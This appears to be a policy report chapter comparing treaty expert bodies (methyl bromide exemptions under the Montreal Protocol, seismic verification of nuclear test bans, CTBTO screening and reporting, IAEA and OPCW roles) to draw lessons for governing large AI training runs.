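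The United States nominated 9,386 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical use in 2006. By October 2004, TEAP had recommended 6,898 tonnes and declined to recommend 2,183, according to a correction to TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004). The correction moved 12 tonnes from "not recommended" to "recommended", which gives an idea of how detailed the committee's work was. About 300 tonnes of the American total are in neither group, probably because the committee was still waiting for information or because the United States requested them later.

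In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*, the parties gave interim approval to disputed portions of the 2006 nominations instead of simply adopting the recommendation. They told the committee to review those portions again, using information that governments submitted by late January 2005. The U.S. government's *United States Request for Reconsideration for 2006* (2005) addressed the disputed uses one at a time, starting with cocoa beans, for which it defended a request for 61.5 tonnes.

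The parties eventually approved 8,082 tonnes, which was 86 per cent of the nomination and 1,184 tonnes more than TEAP had recommended in October 2004. New evidence may have justified some of the increase. But the disputed requests received a second review because governments wanted one, and an applicant with less diplomatic influence might not have obtained it.

### Twelve years of exemptions

TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the American figures since the phase-out date.

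| Year | Nominated (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 86% |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 83% |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 98% |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 84% |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 100% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% |

In 2005, when American consumption should have reached zero, the parties authorised 37 per cent of the 1991 baseline. They approved at least 80 per cent of every American request except the last, for 3 tonnes in 2017, which they rejected. Most of the decline in authorised amounts therefore came from smaller requests. The committee may still have contributed to this decline, because a government that expects questions about each crop has a reason to ask for less. The committee also judged each request against the most recent approved amount, which made it awkward for a government to ask for more.

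Domestic politics also affected the American phase-out of methyl bromide. In 1998, the North American Millers' Association successfully lobbied Congress to move the phase-out from 2001 to 2005. According to World Grain's *NAMA receives final methyl bromide exemption*, EPA officials later told the association that its exemption for 2014 would be its last, and that the decision came from the highest levels of the Obama administration.

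The rule on stocks seems to have had little effect on the recommendations. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the whole exemption for 2005. The parties responded by setting separate figures for how much a country could use and how much it could newly produce or import, with stocks to cover any difference. The committee was reluctant to subtract stocks. The Ozone Secretariat recorded that governments were told in 2017 that the committee had not lowered its recommended amount to account for a party's stocks. TEAP points out that private owners may be unwilling to sell, or may hold the gas for uses that the treaty exempts anyway, such as treating goods in quarantine. Those are fair points, but an applicant can still meet the criterion while its companies hold large stocks.

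By the 2024 round, only one nomination was left, for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The main alternative fumigants were unavailable there because of concerns about groundwater, so local regulation affected what counted as feasible. The committee recommended the full amount, and the parties approved it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator announced that it was cancelling this kind of soil treatment, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

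### Did members' interests shape the advice?

The sociologist Brian Gareau (2010) argues that industry interests largely dominate the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially when scientific uncertainty is high. Uncertainty about methyl bromide was high because whether an alternative worked could depend on the crop and soil. Critics could also point out that the European Community's approved amount fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to 245 in 2008, and that it requested none for 2009, when the United States was still approved for 4,262 tonnes. American officials could reply that their crops, climate and pesticide rules were different. A committee with five American federal employees would have had difficulty convincing outsiders that it had tested that reply rigorously enough.

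The members argued in their defence that only practitioners knew which substitutes worked. This argument has merit, though it is incomplete. A fumigator may want to keep selling methyl bromide treatments, while a company with a rival product wants the committee to find that its product works, but both know things that a professor doesn't. The committee still has this mixture of interests. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*, one consulting expert works for Draslovka, which makes three alternative fumigants and pays for his participation.

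The 2006 figures are also evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that American members controlled the committee, because it refused nearly a quarter of their government's request. The parties later restored about half of the refused amount. National pressure probably had more effect at the meetings where governments decided than inside the committee, and rules for experts cannot reduce the pressure at those meetings.

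### Disclosure and recusal

In 2004 the committee recognised thirteen types of interest, from employment by the applicant to citizenship of the applicant's country. Members did not have to declare citizenship. The committee's guidelines distinguished officials who had worked on a nomination from those who only worked for the same agency. Depending on the interest, a member left the room, stayed to answer technical questions, or took part fully. The co-chairs checked the declarations and kept the forms.

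The parties adopted the present rules in 2012 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which calls it essential "to avoid even the appearance" of a conflict of interest. The rules define a conflict as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions don't count, and neither do past interests that can no longer affect the work. Members must declare their interests and the source of their funding every year, and report any material change within 30 days. They may withhold confidential commercial information, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

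Recusal, or stepping aside from work because of a conflict of interest, can cover both discussion and decision or only the decision. A committee's co-chairs can impose it on an ordinary member, who may appeal to TEAP. Recusing a TEAP member from a topic takes a three-quarters vote of the other members, so five objectors could block it on a panel of 20. A recused member may still answer colleagues' questions.

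There is little evidence on how well these rules work. No member stepped aside in the 2024 round, but members had little reason to, since the only request was a small one from Canada and no Canadian sat on the committee. The secretariat now publishes the declarations, so outsiders can at least check them. In one from 2026, a committee member describes himself as president of a company that fumigates tobacco and grain, but later states that he has no employment or other positions. This is probably carelessness, since he discloses the job elsewhere on the form, but it suggests that nobody checks the forms very closely.

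### An expert body for training runs

If an AI treaty required permission for large training runs, its drafters could borrow much of this procedure. The applicant would carry the burden of proof, and experts could say they were unable to assess a request instead of guessing. The criterion on stocks could also be adapted, so that a company that wants to train a new model for drug discovery might first have to show that no existing model will do. The parties would need to define words like "feasible" in advance, or they would end up judging each applicant by its own method, as they did with methyl bromide.

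Competitors' knowledge would be the hardest thing to reproduce in an AI treaty. If an American grower claimed that only methyl bromide killed a certain fungus, people who had grown the same crop without it could contradict the claim, and so could companies selling alternatives. Anyone who doubted them could run a field trial. An AI developer's rivals know a good deal about training in general, but they can't see its data, methods or internal test results. Giving them access would expose trade secrets and might spread the techniques the treaty was meant to contain. Rivals would also have worse incentives. There are few frontier developers, and each would gain from blocking a competitor's training run, or from approving it if they planned to request the same permission next.

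Mistakes would also be harder to correct with AI. When the parties approved too much methyl bromide, the damage was limited to a known tonnage, and they could approve less the following year. A training run produces a model that people can copy, and refusing the developer's next application would not remove copies that already exist.

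## Measuring nuclear tests before the test ban

Governments cannot directly measure a nuclear explosion that a rival sets off deep underground, so they have to infer its size from the tremor it sends through the Earth. American and Soviet scientists argued for three decades about how to do this. For nearly half of that time, American estimates wrongly put some Soviet tests over a treaty limit, largely because they relied on a formula derived from a test site with different rock.

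### The Geneva experts of 1958

By 1958 fear of radioactive fallout had made a ban on nuclear testing popular, and President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to police one. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a ban a political matter. He later agreed to a meeting, but the two sides never agreed on its purpose. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that Soviet officials saw it as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

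Experts from four Western and four Eastern-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder, partly because the experts had data from only one, an American test called Rainier. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, roughly equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so its first seismic wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake lifts the ground at some stations and lowers it at others. Western experts would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion, arguing that a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires.

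The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal and concluded that building a workable one was "technically feasible", as Physics Today reports. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection when the network recorded an event it couldn't identify.

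The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that new tests in Nevada indicated the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. An air force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists had learned that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated what the network could detect, and used a poor conversion from magnitude to yield.

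Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. They were angrier about an American theory that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity. A second technical group met in late 1959 but could not agree on a joint statement, so the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached their own.

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests that registered a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted that figure in March. According to Richards and Zavales, later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet test site. The limit would therefore have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United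 States.

In March 1960, Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and Soviet officials reported that the tremor matched that of a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Because the report came without supporting details, the American physicist Albert Latter did not accept it. He had reason to want those details, but the report was probably right.

The three powers signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground. The dispute also led to better science. On the advice of an American panel, the US government increased its funding for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to many times that and helped set up a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations.

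### A limit in kilotons and a measurement in magnitudes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Science had little to do with the choice of limit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted. Foreign seismic stations could monitor compliance with any of these three limits.

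Seismologists record magnitude, so they needed a way to convert it to yield. The usual relation is:

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Here mb is the magnitude calculated from P waves, the fastest seismic waves, and Y is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find the constants a and b by plotting explosions of known yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. When b is about 0.8, a magnitude 0.24 higher means twice the yield.

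Richards and Zavales give constants that other researchers published for two sites. For explosions in wet volcanic rock in Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. For Balapan, part of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. Suppose that stations around the world measure a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1:

- With the Semipalatinsk constants, log₁₀(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 158 kilotons.
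- With the Nevada constants, log₁₀(Y) = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons.

The first result is so close to the limit that it could easily be measurement error. The second is more than three times the limit.

The difference comes from the rock beneath the test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old and cold and transmits the wave well. An explosion there registers about 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude higher than an equal one in Nevada, a difference seismologists call the bias. American officials had seen the effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

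Random error, unlike bias, makes some readings too high and others too low. In the 1970s American officials put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists can reduce random error by combining independent methods. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two give a combined factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. But combining P-wave readings from more stations does not remove the bias, because the bias shifts them all in the same direction. The surest remedy is to calibrate the readings by recording explosions of known yield at the same test site.

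### How the bias led to accusations

The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem, so its protocol required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests, along with other data, for each geologically distinct testing area. However, that exchange was due only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete ban. Later, senators hesitated because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, although ratification would have given them data to reduce that doubt. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the two countries began observing the limit.

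In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for bias, but they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. In the example above, half the gap between the two sites is about 0.2 of a magnitude. Subtracting that and applying the Nevada constants gives about 280 kilotons, which still looks like a flagrant breach.

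The reviewers wanted to be fairly sure they did not underestimate the yield of a Soviet test. This aim is sensible for an intelligence service, but it makes false alarms likely when a country tests close to the limit. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. Random error in the estimates would produce this pattern for any country that tested up to the limit. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

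The accusers' best evidence was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years into the treaty. The later tests must have exceeded the limit if the earlier ones were already at it, but nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the earlier yields. The increase may also have come from Soviet planners moving their larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic.

Some officials also misused the uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and that a government planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favour. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this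 as the reason for calling violations likely.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that officials who opposed a complete test ban exploited the dispute to delay one. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the US government for Soviet test data. But they also quote a Pentagon official who, soon after leaving office in 1988, described his former colleagues using the same strategy.

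### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic methods could do about as well once they had been calibrated for the Soviet test site. CORRTEX also needs the testing country's cooperation, so it cannot measure secret tests.

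The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to let the other measure one explosion on its territory, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Before the first blast, an American participant said, "we have never seen Soviet yields before", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

The result in Nevada embarrassed the United States. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that the seismic methods the Americans distrusted had put it at 140. US officials said the true yield was clearly below the limit. They may well have been right, since the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error, but they had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

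In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the explosion at Semipalatinsk. The result was very close to the on-site measurements and supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. A single explosion provides only one data point for calibration, and only for the rock around it, but the Soviet government had also supplied the yields of five past tests.

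In its February 1990 report to Congress, the US government no longer called violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments finished new verification protocols, and the Senate unanimously approved ratification that September. These changes were not due to the experiment alone, because the Cold War was also ending. According to van der Vink and Paine, the United States refused to publish the Soviet yields, although the Soviet Union had agreed to their release. Independent scientists therefore could not use them to check the US government's earlier claims.

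### The Group of Scientific Experts

While the two governments argued over yields, their seismologists were designing a monitoring system together. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, who left an expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group to make at least partial progress (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2019). In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which worked until 1996.

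The GSE's mandate was to specify a network of seismic stations, the communication links between them, and the centres that would process their data. Governments still had to decide whether to ban testing and how small a test a monitoring system must detect. The experts of 1958 lacked this protection, because negotiators treated their estimates as a verdict on whether a treaty was acceptable. The GSE also did not judge whether anyone had cheated. Its third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) describes a system to "assist States in their national verification". This division of responsibility probably helped American and Soviet members keep working together through the years of accusations.

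Governments appointed the members, who came from 30 countries by 1984 and approved their reports by consensus. They divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a country could request when an event looked suspicious.

The group ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

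| Test | What it tried | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchanging Level I data over the world's weather-reporting network | The Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings too |
| 1991 | Exchanging both levels over faster links, with centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | The group replaced the four centres with one |
| From 1995 | Running a prototype of the full system from Arlington | The test ban organisation in Vienna took over the software |

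Earlier trials had revealed weaknesses that might not have shown up in calculations alone. The weather network could carry the data, but extracting measurements at each station took a lot of work. Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere, and the group had almost no experience with transmissions from Africa or South America.

The third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. By the time the prototype centre closed in February 2000, its analysts had reviewed and listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. The negotiators of the 1996 treaty could therefore examine a working system, while their predecessors after 1958 had to argue about a hypothetical one. They settled on 170 seismic stations, close to the number Penney had proposed.

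The GSE did not bring about the test ban, which had to wait until the nuclear powers were willing to stop testing, but by then the seismic part of the monitoring system was largely ready. Brazil and Norway have since taken the group as inspiration for a proposed expert body on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

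### Calibration before accusation

When a treaty limits one quantity and inspectors measure another, the parties need to agree on how to convert between them before anyone uses the result to accuse a government. They also need to agree on a conversion when the limit is itself a proxy. The seismic magnitude limit proposed in 1960 would have been a proxy for explosive yield, and a limit on training compute would be a proxy for an AI model's capability.

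The Threshold Test Ban Treaty rightly provided for an exchange of calibration data, but at the wrong time. Its drafters could have required the exchange at signature, when both governments wanted an agreement and neither had accused the other of violations. The data would also have needed checking. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many experts doubted the value of yields declared by one side alone, and Latter had raised much the same objection in 1960. Both sides can largely meet this objection by measuring the same explosion.

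Governments also need to decide in advance how to treat an estimate slightly over the limit. The 1974 treaty came with an understanding that allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in case bombs exploded with more force than their designers expected. But the governments did not agree on how many estimates above 150 kilotons, or how far above, would count as evidence of cheating, so each could choose its own statistical test.

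Officials who opposed a complete test ban for other reasons would still have opposed it if calibration had been better. But their accusations would have been much harder to sustain, because Soviet scientists and American critics could have checked them against the same explosions.

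## How the CTBTO reports data and leaves the verdict to states

The negotiators of the 1996 test ban kept the division of labour that had suited the Group of Scientific Experts. International staff detect and locate events, and governments decide what those events were. Under the protocol printed in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the staff issue their findings "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

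The treaty is still not in force. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified it (CTBTO, 2026), but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required had not, including the United States and China. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission of all signatory states runs the monitoring system, with a provisional technical secretariat in Vienna. The secretariat can collect and distribute data, but no government can yet use the treaty to demand an explanation from another or to send inspectors, because the council that would handle such requests does not exist.

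### From a tremor to a bulletin

The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and the CTBTO has certified about 90% of them. Of the stations, 170 are seismic, 11 monitor for underwater explosions, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The negotiators compared possible networks by imagining a one-kiloton explosion, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter written mostly by the organisation's staff.

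The country responsible for each station owns and operates it, an arrangement that Western experts rejected in 1958. Stations now authenticate their data so staff in Vienna can check that nobody has altered it. Seismic stations also report whether the door or lid of the instrument vault is open.

The 50 primary seismic stations transmit data continuously, with a delay of less than five minutes. At the International Data Centre, the part of the secretariat that processes the data, computers detect signals in each station's recording and measure their arrival time, strength and direction. They then group signals from different stations that could have come from the same event, and estimate where and when it happened.

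According to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the computers produce a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six. The later lists are more accurate because they include data from auxiliary seismic stations, which send recordings only on request, and from sound waves, which travel slowly through the air.

Human review begins with the third list. Analysts check every event on it because the computers sometimes match a signal to the wrong event, split one event into two, or list one that never happened. The analysts keep about half of the entries. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which has contained between 34,000 and 39,000 events in most recent years.

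Radioactive material can take up to two weeks to drift to a detector, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. The delay matters because only the products of nuclear fission prove that an explosion was nuclear, since seismic waves cannot show whether it was nuclear or chemical.

Governments receive the raw recordings as well as the bulletins, and many have set up national data centres to analyse them. A government can also ask the staff in Vienna to filter events by criteria it chooses, or to help it identify the source of a particular event. Under the protocol, the results of either request count as that government's work. The organisation can therefore do much of the analysis without issuing its own conclusion.

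### The reports on North Korea's 2009 test

North Korea's nuclear test of 25 May 2009 began to register at 00:54 GMT. Governments had an automatic estimate of its time, place and size by 02:24, before North Korea announced the test, according to the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK nuclear test*. More precise estimates followed two and four hours later. CTBTO staff gave governments a technical briefing that morning, according to *Next phase in the analysis of the announced DPRK nuclear test*. The signatory states met the next day and condemned the test.

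Analysts issued the reviewed bulletin within 48 hours, compared with the usual four to six days in 2008. The CTBTO reported that they had data from 61 seismic stations and located the event to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that inspectors may search under the treaty.

The organisation's head, Tibor Tóth, told reporters that member states would have to judge whether the event was nuclear, according to Space War's *N Korean event near 2006 nuclear test site*. He was waiting for radioactive gases to reach the detectors, but no station ever found any from this test. Tóth still deplored North Korea's action as a serious violation of the norm against testing, which he could do without overstepping his role because North Korea had itself announced the test.

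### How screening nearly discarded a nuclear test

After the analysts finish, computers apply event screening, which sets aside events that look natural or non-nuclear. An earthquake 50 kilometres down is easy to set aside because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. Shallow events are harder, and the most effective test for them compares two kinds of seismic wave.

Body waves travel through the Earth's interior and surface waves travel along its surface. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from each, called mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. When an earthquake and an underground explosion have the same mb, the earthquake usually has the larger Ms. The data centre therefore drew a line on a graph of the two magnitudes:

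Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

If an event lay above the line by more than the margin of error, the computers set it aside as an earthquake. North Korea's 2009 test had an mb of 4.5, for which the line gives 1.25 × 4.5 − 2.2, or about 3.4. Its Ms was 3.6, so it fell on the earthquake side, and only the margin of error kept it on the list of potentially suspicious events. The country's first test, in 2006, had also come close to being set aside.

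In *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, Koch, a seismologist at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences, found that stations to the west and north-west of the test had recorded unusually strong surface waves. The bulletin had left out several of these stations. When he added seven more stations from the network and dropped some doubtful readings, the average Ms rose to 3.74, further into the range typical of earthquakes. With this better data, the computers would probably have discarded the nuclear explosion as an earthquake.

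The slope of the line was part of the problem. At magnitude 6, an explosion stayed on the list if its Ms was at least 0.7 below its mb. At magnitude 4.5, the gap had to be almost 1.1, and the 2009 North Korean test had a gap of only 0.9. The line was therefore most likely to fail for small explosions, which are the ones a cheating government would choose. In 2012, Neil Selby and two British colleagues, Peter Marshall and David Bowers, revised the screening line. They preferred a slope of 1, which requires the same gap at every magnitude. If that gap had been 0.7, for example, the North Korean test would have stayed on the list by a margin of 0.2.

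In *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, Anderson and Selby (2012) proposed treating every event as an explosion until there is strong evidence that it is not one. In their example, Ms minus mb averages −1.4 for explosions and was −0.93 for the 2009 test, a difference of 0.47. To judge how surprising that difference is, they separated two kinds of error. Noise at individual stations has a variance of 0.1, and averaging over 27 stations reduces this to almost nothing. Error that affects every station alike has a variance of 0.15, which averaging does not reduce. The combined standard error is √(0.15 + 0.1/27), or about 0.39.

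The test was therefore about 1.2 standard errors from the average explosion, and a real explosion would look at least that much like an earthquake 12 per cent of the time. The usual calculation left out the shared error and put the chance at about zero, which would have ruled out an explosion. The same kind of error had also distorted American estimates of Soviet yields.

Seismologists still do not fully understand why the comparison works. The method was based on past explosions, mostly at sites outside North Korea. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) pointed out that North Korea's first three tests all had higher surface-wave magnitudes than other explosions of similar size.

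### Who decides what the computers may discard

Screening removes less than its name suggests. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the typical results for events in the reviewed bulletin:

| Result of screening | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Set aside as natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Too small to screen (mb below 3.5) | 35% |
| Not enough data | 19% |
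| Screened but not set aside | 14% |

The screened bulletin still contains about two-thirds of all events, or roughly 25,000 a year, so it does not amount to a list of suspected tests. Governments and other users hold 117 subscriptions to the full reviewed bulletin and only 15 to the screened one. They may prefer to do their own filtering. The data centre's training courses also do not cover screening, which may be another reason.

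The staff share the choice of screening criteria with Working Group B, the Preparatory Commission's verification committee, which is open to every signatory state. Governments send diplomats and technical experts, who review the secretariat's work and make recommendations to the Commission. Anderson and Selby prepared their proposal for the group's 39th session. At its 49th session, the group kept one criterion out of use, a comparison of two types of body wave recorded at nearby stations, because it increased the risk of screening out an explosion.

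That decision needed more than seismology, because a stricter filter saves analysts' time but may hide a test. Governments made that tradeoff before any particular country was accused of testing.

Working Group B's members represent governments, so it is not a scientific advisory panel in the usual sense. The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts serving as individuals, but the parties can create one only after the treaty enters into force.

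### From a suspicion to an inspection

Once the treaty is in force, a party that suspects another of a nuclear test can ask that government directly, and the government must answer within 48 hours. The party can also ask the head of the secretariat for relevant information, or send its question through the Executive Council of 51 member states, which must pass it on and return the answer within four days.

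These procedures have received much less attention than the monitoring network. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, warn that a formal request draws public attention that governments could misuse. They suggest that governments first build confidence informally, for example through voluntary visits to test sites.

A government can also request an on-site inspection without first asking for an explanation. It may base the request on the network's data, its own satellites and instruments, or both. The accused government has up to 72 hours to explain, and the Council must vote within 96 hours of the request. Approval requires 30 votes in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against, and 22 members can block an inspection by doing either.

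If the Council approves, up to 40 inspectors, none of them from the accusing or accused country, can search the area for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70. They report their factual findings, and inspectors who disagree can attach their own observations. The Council then considers whether the country broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The secretariat has no vote in the Council or in the full meeting of the parties, which can suspend a country's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures against it.

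### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash* reports that an American official said China had used decoupling to hide its activities. Decoupling means muffling an explosion, for instance by setting it off in a large cavity. China denied the charge and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

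The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, responded the same day. He said the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date in question. He added that more detailed analysis since then had not changed that finding.

On 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the signals came from a station in Kazakhstan in the CTBTO's own network. Floyd then said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far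 below the 500-tonne level. From this data alone, he said, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

The two statements can be reconciled, but they leave different impressions. Floyd mentioned the detection limit in both, but a sentence about finding nothing is easier to quote than a caveat about small explosions. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, which found no seismic event at the test site, cited the first statement as further confirmation. The second statement supports that view much less, because if nobody can tell what caused the two events, the data neither confirms nor rules out a test.

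Screening could not have helped, because it only covers events of magnitude 3.5 or above. An inspection might have helped, since Chalmers and Wingo report that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons. But the coordinates in Floyd's second statement are about 60 kilometres apart, and an inspection area cannot be more than 50 kilometres across, so the Council would have had to choose one location or wait for a better estimate.

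There was no verdict because the evidence was weak, not because the rule leaves judgment to states. An expert body with full authority to decide would have had the same two faint signals, and an honest one would have declined to rule. A verdict needed a better measurement or an inspection. The 2009 test doesn't show that the rule does harm either, because North Korea admitted what it had done. The rule would do the most harm if the evidence were strong and a powerful government denied testing. No such case has yet arisen under the test ban.

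### Bodies with more say

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, gives its staff a larger role than the CTBTO does. Under its statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who sends the report to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, which decides how to respond. Chalmers and Wingo note that the agency's agreements with countries restrict whom it may tell about what its inspectors learn. Other governments therefore have to take much of its analysis on trust, whereas CTBTO members, who are given no verdict, can examine the recordings themselves.

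The IAEA's role also exposes it to blame. In June 2025 its Board, drawing on a report by the director general, declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Although Israel had been preparing the strikes for much longer, Iran accused the agency of paving the way for them and suspended cooperation within weeks. Inspectors lost access just when governments most wanted to know what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

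The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) went further still by identifying who was responsible for attacks. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint investigation with the United Nations named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW member states voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own staff. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.

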